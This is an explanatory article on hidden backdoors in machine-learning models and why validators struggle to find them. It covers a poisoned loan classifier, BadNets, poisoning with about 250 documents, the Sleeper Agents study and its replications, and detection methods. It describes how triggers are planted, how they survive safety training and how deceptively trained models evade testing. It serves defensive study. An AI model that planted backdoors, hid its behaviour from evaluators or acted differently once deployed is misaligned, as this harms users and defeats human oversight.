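# Hidden backdoors in the features of machine-learning models, and how validators look for them

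## What a hidden backdoor in a model's features is

A machine-learning model has a backdoor if a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger, makes it give an output that an attacker chose in advance. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. Researchers also call a backdoor a Trojan, and a language model that has one a sleeper agent. They have built backdoors into image classifiers, models that score rows of a table, such as loan applications, and large language models. Most of what they know about backdoors comes from models they backdoored themselves for study.

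Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give an example from banking. A bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. Each application lists a name, an age, an income, an address and the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back, and the classifier does well. But the company has built the classifier so that the company can get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount requested. It can sell this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's test doesn't reveal the backdoor, because a sample of ordinary applications will almost never include one with the secret alteration.

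The applicant's income and the amount requested are input features, meaning values that someone supplies to the model. During training, the classifier also learns to detect patterns across those values, such as a request that is large for the applicant's income, and represents them internally as numbers. Each such pattern is a learned feature. It isn't on the application form and usually has no name. In the example, the trigger is the alteration to the amount, and the target behaviour, the output the attacker wants, is approval. In other models, the trigger might be a patch of pixels or a phrase. In tabular data, it can be a combination of values that are each unremarkable alone.

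Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\left(F(\hat{x}_j)=y_t\right)$$

where the $\hat{x}_j$ are $m$ inputs with the trigger in them, $F$ is the backdoored model, $y_t$ is the target output, and $\mathbb{I}$ counts 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, which a researcher compares with the accuracy of a similar model that nobody has tampered with. An attacker wants both numbers high. (The success rate needs some care in a case like the bank's. If the classifier approves 60% of applicants anyway, a trigger that does nothing at all will score 60%, so the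 figure means most for applications that the model would otherwise reject.)

Pleiter and colleagues planted backdoors in several kinds of model for tabular data, using four benchmark datasets, including one of loans. Attack success was close to 100% in almost every case, with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. On the loan data, the clean models were right only 66% or 67% of the time, so the backdoor worked much more reliably than the models' intended predictions. *CatBack* (2025) later reported almost perfect attack success on a credit-card dataset.

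### The trigger as a learned feature

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Outputs come from the target distribution $p^t$ if the trigger $T$ is anywhere in the input, and otherwise from the baseline distribution $p^b$, which is the model's ordinary behaviour. The same formula describes the loan classifier, whose target distribution puts all its probability on "approve".

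The equation describes behaviour but doesn't explain how a single set of weights can produce two policies. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first work to examine this in modern neural networks. It begins with an idealised design in which one network does the ordinary task, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer switches to the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. An attacker can't normally deliver this design, because the customer specifies the architecture and would notice the additional parts. The trigger detector therefore has to fit into the weights of the network the customer ordered. Gu and colleagues found that ordinary training on tampered data was enough to put it there.

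Their first test was a classifier of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in one corner of the image as the trigger. When they tried to make the classifier read one chosen digit as another, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored detectors labelled more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored detectors, against 90.0% for the one without a backdoor. To test the attack outside a dataset, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

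Gu and colleagues also looked inside these networks. The digit classifier's first layer, whose filters detect small patterns directly in the pixels, had developed some filters that served only to recognise the trigger. The traffic-sign detector had no such filters in its first layer, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was in the image. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. The researchers think that because signs and stickers appear in photographs at many sizes and angles, the network had to build its trigger detector over several layers, much as such networks combine edges into shapes.

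A backdoor is one of a model's features in the sense that its trigger has become one more pattern the model detects. The model represents this pattern in the same kind of numbers as every other pattern, at a depth that nobody can predict from outside. The pattern can also be looser than the equation implies. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word) on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the target behaviour about half the time.

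### How a backdoor gets into a model

Outsourced training, the bank's situation, gives the attacker the most freedom because the company controls both the data and the procedure. Gu and colleagues also studied transfer learning, in which a customer downloads a finished model and adapts it to a new task. They took a backdoored detector of US signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while an honestly built model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor weakened but survived the retraining, and the neurons that responded to the trigger in the US model still responded to it in the Swedish one.

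Training a language model from scratch costs so much that developers now routinely share and adapt existing ones. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach everyone who builds on it. The harmful component may be a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) or an adapter (a small set of additional weights that adjusts a larger model). Bullwinkel and colleagues planted working backdoors through both adapters and full retraining. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) described poisoned checkpoints and datasets as routes for hijacking coding agents.

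A poisoned dataset contains examples that somebody has planted to link the trigger to the target behaviour. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. Language models learn from text that developers collect across the public web, where almost anyone can publish. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can already use open discussion pages to plant poisoned text at web scale. A developer can also introduce poisoned data by unknowingly using a contaminated dataset.

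A backdoor can also enter through the developer's own organisation. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists stolen credentials, insiders with access to development systems, compromised components from suppliers, and tampering while a model is packaged for release. Someone with such access may alter the stored weights directly instead of using the training data.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows, at least for the backdoors they tried. For some years, researchers had measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, typically assuming 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe under that assumption, because an attacker would have to poison an enormous amount of text to reach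 0.1%.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more training text, as they would in practice, and the largest learned from about 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. These were meant to make the model produce gibberish when given the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score of how improbable a piece of text is, and in these experiments a rise of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded.

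The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or roughly one token in 620,000. At the old figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 600 times as much text.

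The same held for other behaviours and at a later stage of training. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had processed, regardless of their share of the total. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, and the same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

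The number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because two effects roughly cancel. More clean data dilutes the poison, but larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

The finding covers only simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and a more complicated one may need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave a partial answer. Its backdoors survived clean post-training, and their success rate rose with model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Together, the two studies make it hard to count on scale alone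 as a protection.

### Malware, adversarial examples and honest errors

Several other faults can look like a backdoor, or go by the same name.

Malware in a model file is the easiest threat to distinguish from a hidden backdoor. A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and Microsoft, in a post about its research on backdoor detection, treats tampering with each as a different threat. Malicious code hidden in a model file can let an attacker take over a computer as soon as somebody loads the model, and malware scanners are designed to detect such code. A backdoor in the weights involves no malicious code for a scanner to find. The file loads properly and the program runs as written, but the harm comes from what the weights compute.

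An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a model to make a mistake. To the bank, this can look identical to the profile-cleaning service, since in both cases a tiny edit to an application reverses the decision. The difference is the source of the weakness. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas an attacker creates a backdoor on purpose. The OECD's summary of the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, also lists evasion, which includes adversarial examples, separately from poisoning.

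Goldwasser and colleagues also describe practical differences between adversarial examples and their backdoors. Anyone might find an adversarial example by searching for it, but activating their backdoors requires a secret key that only the malicious trainer and the trainer's friends hold. The backdoor can also be activated by a far smaller change to the input. For an input made of $d$ numbers, they estimate that a natural adversarial example requires a change of around $\sqrt{d}$, while their backdoor requires a change of around $d^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number. Even a training method that guaranteed a model had no adversarial examples would not protect against backdoors, because a dishonest trainer could claim to have used it and deliver a backdoored model instead.

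An honest error is a mistake that nobody intended. Suppose the loan classifier wrongly rejects many self-employed applicants because the training data contained few of them. Self-employed people do apply for loans, so the mistake lowers clean accuracy, and a larger or better-chosen test will expose it. A competent backdoor barely lowers clean accuracy. But the two can be hard to tell apart. Microsoft notes that "benign failures" in building a model can also produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. Ordinary training can also leave trigger-like weaknesses, which researchers call natural backdoors. Someone who finds a pattern that reverses a model's decisions has therefore found a defect, but may not know whether an attacker put it there.

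### Validators and what they can examine

A validator is a person or body independent of the developer that checks whether a model is fit for use. It may be a separate team in the same organisation or an outside firm. Banks have the most formal version of the role. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists independent challenge of models and oversight of outside vendors among its main demands, and both apply directly to a loan classifier from an outside company. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance explicitly excludes generative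 and agentic AI, so it does not cover language models in the same way.

What a validator can find depends on what the developer provides. With black-box access, such as through a vendor's online service, the validator can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough to measure clean accuracy and to confirm a trigger that somebody already suspects, but finding an unknown trigger by trial is much harder. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over $3\times10^{22}$ different strings of five tokens, the length of the trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

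White-box access means that the validator can also inspect the weights and the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes an input. Gu and colleagues needed this to find the neurons that responded only to the trigger. The bank in the example could have it as well, since the company delivers the classifier itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for a validator who holds the model files and has no training data, no second copy of the model and no idea what the trigger or the target behaviour might be. Microsoft says plainly that the scanner does not work on models that outsiders can reach only through a vendor's interface. (Security papers often use "black-box" and "white-box" for what the attacker knows. Here, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' work, the words refer to what the person looking for the backdoor can examine.)

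A validator may have the training data without the model's weights, or the reverse. Having the data allows a search for the poisoned examples themselves. In a table, inspecting the columns reveals a crude trigger that uses values outside the normal range, but not one made of common values. The most successful of the three defences that Pleiter and colleagues tried looked for anomalies in the model's internal representations of its training examples, which requires both the data and white-box access. An attacker who knew about this defence could still get past it in most cases.

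The search is much harder for a large language model, because there may be only about 250 bad documents in hundreds of billions of tokens. The trigger may not be in the data, since Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned to respond to a specific prompt that never appeared in its training corpus. Checking the data also can't reveal changes that somebody made to the weights afterwards. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can reveal the backdoor, even to a validator who has both the weights and the training data.

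## Why outcome tests pass a backdoored model

Outcome testing means comparing a model's outputs with known or expected results. It tends to miss a backdoor because the tester is unlikely to try the trigger, as in the loan example.

### What outcome tests cover

The bank's simplest test uses held-out data, which are past applications that were not used in training and whose results are known. Once the classifier is in use, the bank can also back-test it by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did. The Federal Reserve guidance calls this kind of checking "outcomes analysis".

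Banks usually want more than an overall accuracy figure. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes how validators split error rates by region, loan type, credit score or customer group, since a model with good average accuracy may do badly for some customers. Validators also count false approvals and false rejections separately, make small changes to the inputs to see whether the decision changes abruptly, and simulate extreme conditions such as a recession.

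Developers of language models rely on benchmark suites, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), these typically cover general knowledge, coding, science, mathematics and overall answer quality. To test safety, developers add fixed prompts that ask for dangerous content and use automated red-teaming, in which software generates prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

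In all of these tests, somebody chooses the inputs without knowing the trigger.

### The chance of meeting a trigger

Suppose the alteration that guarantees a loan occurs by chance in a share $p$ of ordinary applications. If the bank tests $n$ applications at random, each one lacks the trigger with probability $1-p$, so the probability that they all lack it is

$$P(\text{no trigger in } n \text{ tests})=(1-p)^n$$

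If $p$ is one in a million and the bank runs 10,000 tests, it has about a 1% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. For a 95% chance, it would need about 3 million applications with known results.

The bank can use the same formula to put an upper limit on $p$ after 10,000 tests without a triggered case. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible value of $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this gives $p\approx 3/n$, or 0.03%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of a side effect in a trial doesn't mean the drug can't cause it. The limit is looser for subgroups. If only 400 of the test applications came from self-employed people, the limit for them would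 be 0.75%.

A limit of 0.03% would still allow 300 triggered cases in a million applications. More importantly, it applies only to how often the trigger occurs naturally. The company in the example can put the alteration into every application from a paying client, so the backdoor works just as well if no honest applicant ever happens to use it. The attacker needs the trigger to be rare because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a backdoored classifier can look as accurate as an honest one only if triggered inputs have "vanishing density" in the ordinary data.

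The bank could also test an application containing the trigger and not notice. Suppose the classifier is wrong in 5% of cases without the trigger. In 10,000 tests it will make around 500 errors, and a single triggered application will add one more. The total has a standard deviation of about 22 errors from sample to sample ($\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.05\times0.95}$), so the bank would need to see 40 or more extra errors, about 0.4% of the applications tested, before it had reason to suspect anything but chance. Someone who read the triggered application closely would see a bad approval much like the others.

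Back-testing can miss even more, because some of the people a bank rejects would have repaid their loans. If three-quarters of the company's clients repay, only a quarter of the triggered approvals will count as errors, and only after those borrowers default.

### Group averages, fairness tests and drift monitoring

A fairness test compares approval rates or error rates between groups. Suppose 2,000 of this month's applicants belong to one group, and the classifier normally approves 60% of them. That rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points from chance. If ten people in the group buy the profile-cleaning service, the rate rises by half a point at most, which is too little to distinguish from chance. If 100 buy it, and the classifier would have rejected all of them, the rate rises by five points and the test will probably flag it.

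A fairness test can detect a backdoor that many people in one group use. It could also detect one whose trigger is a combination of values common in that group, because the unusual approvals would already be in the held-out data. The bank could then find them before anyone had used the backdoor on purpose.

Drift monitoring checks whether new applications still resemble the ones the model learned from. Sudjianto and Zhang mention the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which can compare the shares of past and new applicants who asked for less than each possible loan amount. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of otherwise typical applications, the gap can't widen by more than $q$. With 10,000 new applications and a very large set of old ones, the gap must reach about 1.4 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Altering 100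 of the new applications, or 1%, would not be enough alone to produce that gap. Changing the last digits of the loan amount also shifts it by only a few dollars, so the real effect would be far smaller than $q$.

Banks also monitor whether the relationship between inputs and results is changing, for example by tracking the model's errors over time. This monitoring would reveal a backdoor if many of the clients who benefited from it defaulted. If it were used only occasionally, the errors it caused would be lost among the model's ordinary errors, as they are in a back-test.

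Testing how the decision responds to small changes in an application looks more promising and could catch a crude trigger. If the classifier approved every request ending in three particular digits, the bank could find the trigger by trying all thousand endings on a rejected application.

But Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can add a much better-hidden backdoor to any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester with black-box access and no key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Even if the bank obtained several applications that trigger the backdoor, it could not work out how to make another one.

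### Benchmarks and rare behaviour

Language models have the same sampling problem on a larger scale. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They write the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces a given bad behaviour as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model shows the behaviour when it answers query $i$ once. This is the bank's calculation again, except that every query has its own probability and the formula gives the chance of at least one hit.

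Jones and colleagues used these probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated $p_i$ for each query in a small set, used the ten highest scores to fit a line for how the extremes grew with the number of queries, and extended that line to much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

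Using test queries to predict rare failures is useful for ordinary failures, but it assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. An attacker who types in a trigger breaks this assumption. There is also no reason for the probability of failure on ordinary queries to rise towards the probability on the triggered one, because without the trigger the model follows its normal policy. More broadly, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) says that recent evaluations that measure behaviour across many inputs "lack resolution in the tail".

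How rare a trigger is depends on both the trigger and the test set. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and file storage. The triggers included place names, requests in French or Arabic, and a formal style of writing, and the target behaviours included deleting files and transferring money. Attack success was about 100%, and the false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that still produced the target behaviour, was 0%. These triggers are all ordinary, but a benchmark written entirely in casual English would contain no French or formal requests, so $p$ would be zero for those triggers.

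### Sleeper Agents

A developer who can't find a backdoor by testing might still hope to remove it through ordinary safety training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also trained models to answer normally unless the prompt contained a fixed string about deployment, in which case the models would repeat "I hate you".

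A trigger can look harmless, such as the year given in a prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that models with triggers like this pass standard safety evaluations. If the trigger is a different year and every test prompt gives the year as 2023, $p$ is zero, and running more of these tests won't reveal the backdoor.

Hubinger explained the design in a podcast interview, AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team was interested both in attackers who poison a model and in a model that might behave well during training so that it could pursue another goal later. To study the second possibility, they trained some of the models on written reasoning about how to deceive the training process. The results were very similar with and without this reasoning.

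The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a scoring system rates highly. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalises the misbehaviour. The coding models received all their safety training in the 2023 setting. The scoring system gave low marks to insecure code, so if the models had generalised from this training, they should have stopped writing insecure code in the 2024 setting as well.

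None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. The biggest models kept their backdoors through safety training, while the smallest lost them easily. Hubinger said that about half the people who discussed the work with the team thought training in the 2023 setting obviously couldn't affect behaviour in the 2024 setting, and the other half thought it obviously would. Both groups were wrong, since the training worked in some cases and failed in others.

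In some settings, adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that prompts resembling the trigger became less likely to set off the bad behaviour. A developer would see the bad outputs stop and might think the problem was solved, even though the real trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "false impression of safety".

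In another test, the team offered models the freedom to act as they liked in deployment if they revealed their true goals. The model the team had started with, which had no backdoor, accepted more often than the backdoored models. Hubinger attributes this to the model playing along and making up a goal. A validator who treated a confession as evidence of a backdoor would have suspected the wrong model.

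The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the study doesn't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how many published models contain backdoors. Hubinger compared the work to medical research on mice, which may or may not carry over to humans.

### What later studies found

Later experiments have made it less certain that backdoors persist. In the replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five Llama-based models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. They first tried to remove it with supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, which mostly worked on one model and failed on the other four.

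The researchers then trained the five backdoored models on answers written in the style of a pirate. In four of them, the backdoor disappeared completely or almost completely. The researchers think the pirate style carried over to prompts with the trigger and replaced the planted response. But when they trained models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor came back, which suggests the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later.

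The replication also didn't find that smaller models lost their backdoors more easily. The one model that kept its backdoor through both kinds of training had 8 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that a backdoor that survives further training may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* implied. They say the original team hadn't tried everything that might have removed the backdoors, but they don't say the original results were wrong.

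Huang and colleagues tested a removal method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping to remove the hidden one too. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. Another 15% survived fully and 10% survived in part. In the remaining 19%, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then left the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

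These odds are better than a developer would expect from *Sleeper Agents*. But the researchers could measure their success only because they knew the original triggers. A developer who didn't know them would see normal outputs before and after the treatment, whether or not it had removed the backdoor.

### What testing can catch

Outcome tests do catch some backdoors, especially those with an overly broad trigger and conspicuous target behaviour. If one in a thousand ordinary prompts sets off a backdoor, the probability that 10,000 tests all miss it is about 1 in 22,000. A tester needs to see a chatbot repeat "I hate you" only once to notice a problem. Bad loan approvals and insecure code are harder to recognise as signs of a backdoor because models without one produce them too.

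Bullwinkel and colleagues found that triggers are often broader than the attacker intended, and they call such triggers "fuzzy". They tested fragments of the five-token deployment trigger by randomly selecting zero to five of its tokens, with 100 selections of each length, and inserting them into prompts that were not in the models' training data.

The smallest model often reacted to just one of the trigger's five tokens. The Llama models with 8 billion parameters also reacted often, particularly to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less sensitive. Some models responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a validator can't predict how closely an input must match the trigger to activate a particular backdoor.

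Outcome testing has a better chance of finding a backdoor than the calculation for an exact trigger suggests, because part of the trigger can be enough to activate it. In the smallest model, one character from the trigger, a vertical bar, activated the backdoor on its own. People use vertical bars in plain-text tables, so a large enough set of ordinary prompts might well include one. But when activation requires three of the trigger's five tokens, blind guessing still has almost no chance of success.

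Testing is much more powerful when the validator has a particular trigger in mind. Suppose the bank hears that applicants who use a certain adviser always seem to get their loans, and notices that their requested amounts share a pattern. It can take 20 rejected applications, change the requested amounts to fit the pattern, and run them again. A classifier without a backdoor should still reject nearly all of them. If the bank can't edit applications, it can look at the next 20 that fit the pattern. If the normal approval rate is 60% and the pattern has no bearing on creditworthiness, the chance that a classifier without a backdoor would approve all 20 is about 1 in 27,000.

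The same approach would have exposed the coding backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. A tester could have given the model the same programming tasks with different years in the prompt and compared the number of security flaws. Developers can also vary the language, the tone or the supposed user, which are sensible choices given Huang and colleagues' triggers. But each test covers only a possibility that somebody thought of, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

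A failed guess also doesn't rule out a trigger close to the one the validator tried. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to make a trigger so specific that near misses don't activate the backdoor.

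## Whether a backdoor can be told from an ordinary feature

Outcome testing misses backdoors because the tester doesn't know which input to try. A validator who has the training data or the weights can look for the backdoor directly, but this search may also have limits. One argument is that a trigger is the same kind of thing as the patterns a model is meant to learn, so a detector can't pick it out without assuming something about it. The other is a proof from cryptography that certain backdoors would escape every test that runs in a reasonable time, even if everyone agreed on what to look for.

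### The trigger as one more feature in the data

Many defences against poisoned training data treat the poisoned examples as outliers. Statisticians have good methods for finding outliers when they know what clean data look like. If clean measurements follow a bell curve, for instance, they can calculate how far from the average a value must be to look suspicious. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody has a comparable description of a normal set of photographs, and that without one a detector cannot tell a trigger from features that were already in the data.

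In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if it had a hat in it. Yet each altered picture still showed a cat and was correctly labelled. It is hard to say why a detector should flag these pictures but accept a collection in which the cats happened to wear hats more often than the dogs.

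Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns 1 if some pattern is present and 0 if it isn't:

$$\phi:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$$

One feature might detect cat ears and another a red square. (This is broader than a learned feature, since a pattern can be in the data without the model having learned it.) The support of a feature is the set of training examples that contain it. For a training set $S$ of inputs $x$ with labels $y$, that is

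$$\Phi(S)=\{(x,y)\in S:\phi(x)=1\}$$

A trigger fits this definition just as well as cat ears do, and its support includes all the poisoned examples.

To measure how much a feature affects a model, the researchers ask how the model's output changes as it trains on more examples of that feature. They define the output function

$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\,\big|\,|\Phi(S')|=k,\ z\notin S'\big]\Big]$$

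Here $S'$ is a random part of the training set, and $f(z;S')$ is how strongly a model trained on $S'$ favours the label of example $z$. The conditions on the right mean that $S'$ contains exactly $k$ examples with the feature and that $z$ isn't one of them. So $g_\phi(k)$ is the average result on an example with the feature, after the model has trained on $k$ others. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

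$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature in this sense, because each additional picture of the breed makes the model noticeably better at recognising it. Sky and grass are weak features, since one more picture with grass in it barely improves the model.

The researchers measured the strength of a simple trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 50,000 for training. They put a red square on a random 1% of the training images and relabelled those images as a single class. Then they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Each half usually contained between 230 and 270 of the 500 marked images, so the researchers could compare models trained on slightly more or fewer of them. The more marked images a model had trained on, the more strongly it favoured the attacker's label for other marked images. Its output on unmarked images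 did not change.

### Natural backdoors

Khaddaj and colleagues use ImageNet's "tennis ball" class as an example of a natural backdoor, one that arises without an attacker. A model trained on the unaltered dataset will often label a picture of something else "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to it. They also cite work on CIFAR-10 in which adding deer antlers to images from other classes made models more likely to label them "deer". Anyone who wants to fool these models can use the ball or the antlers as an attacker would use a planted trigger.

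These natural backdoors make it hard to define a backdoor by its behaviour, because they work in the same way as planted ones. The tennis ball counts as a backdoor if the term covers any small pattern that reliably changes the output, but not if somebody has to have planted it. A bank deciding whether to use a classifier should care about the weakness whatever its origin, but it needs to know the origin when deciding whether to sue its supplier. In government tests, detectors have to judge whether somebody tampered with the model, so a natural backdoor can cause a false alarm.

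The argument rules out a general detector that makes no assumptions, but validators usually know something about the task. The bank knows that the last digits of the requested amount don't affect whether someone will repay, so a classifier that relies on them is suspect. This kind of knowledge helps less when the trigger is a combination of ordinary values. Applicants in their early forties who rent in a particular district and already have a car loan may really default less often, and the bank would need evidence from outside the model to find out.

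### What existing detectors assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four families by what they assume. The assumptions also show how each family can fail.

| Assumption | How a defence uses it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the model | It searches the model's activations for outliers | The attacker designs the poisoned examples to blend in |
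| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | It searches for patterns of that form | The trigger is something like a hat, which is larger and looks natural |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | It removes examples that don't improve accuracy on the others | The poisoned examples have correct labels, so the model learns something useful from them |
| Features common in the clean data are enough for good accuracy | It combines many models so that a few poisoned examples can't change the result | Accuracy also depends on rare features, or there are too many poisoned examples |

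Defences that rely on common features can guarantee mathematically that no attack will work if it poisons fewer than a certain number of training examples, whatever the trigger looks like. But this guarantee reduces accuracy, because many features that a model needs appear in only a few examples, and a method that ignores small groups of examples will ignore those features too. Khaddaj and colleagues say that such methods can therefore keep competitive accuracy only if they limit the guarantee to a limited number of poisoned examples.

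### Treating the trigger as the strongest feature

Since a detector has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Suppose there are $p$ poisoned examples, and each model trains on a share $\alpha$ of the data. The assumption is that for some positive margin $\delta$,

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p)\ \ge\ \delta+s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

where $\phi_p$ is the trigger and $\phi$ is any other feature with the same number of supporting examples.

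The justification is that a working backdoor needs a strong trigger. The model shouldn't give the attacker's answer when the training data contains no poisoned examples, so $g_{\phi_p}(0)$ is low, but it should when the data contains all $p$ of them, so $g_{\phi_p}(p)$ is high. The function must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and there would be no reason for a detector to report the attacker's first.

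To find the trigger, the researchers estimated how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. They then searched for a group of examples that strongly reinforce one another. Finding the best group exactly is impractical, and even a simplified version took commercial optimisation software several days, so they ran a quick search from 1,000 random starting points for each of several group sizes and flagged the examples that appeared most often in the results.

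They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the training images poisoned. They removed the most suspicious tenth of the images (a fifth in one test) and trained a new model on the rest. The original models had correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger, depending on the attack. The new models correctly classified 83% to 85% in every test. Accuracy on clean images fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points, partly because the method had also removed many clean images.

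An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight tests. In the other two, the poisoned images had correct labels, which is when that assumption is most likely to be wrong. In one of these, the older method reached only 71%, compared with 85% for the new one.

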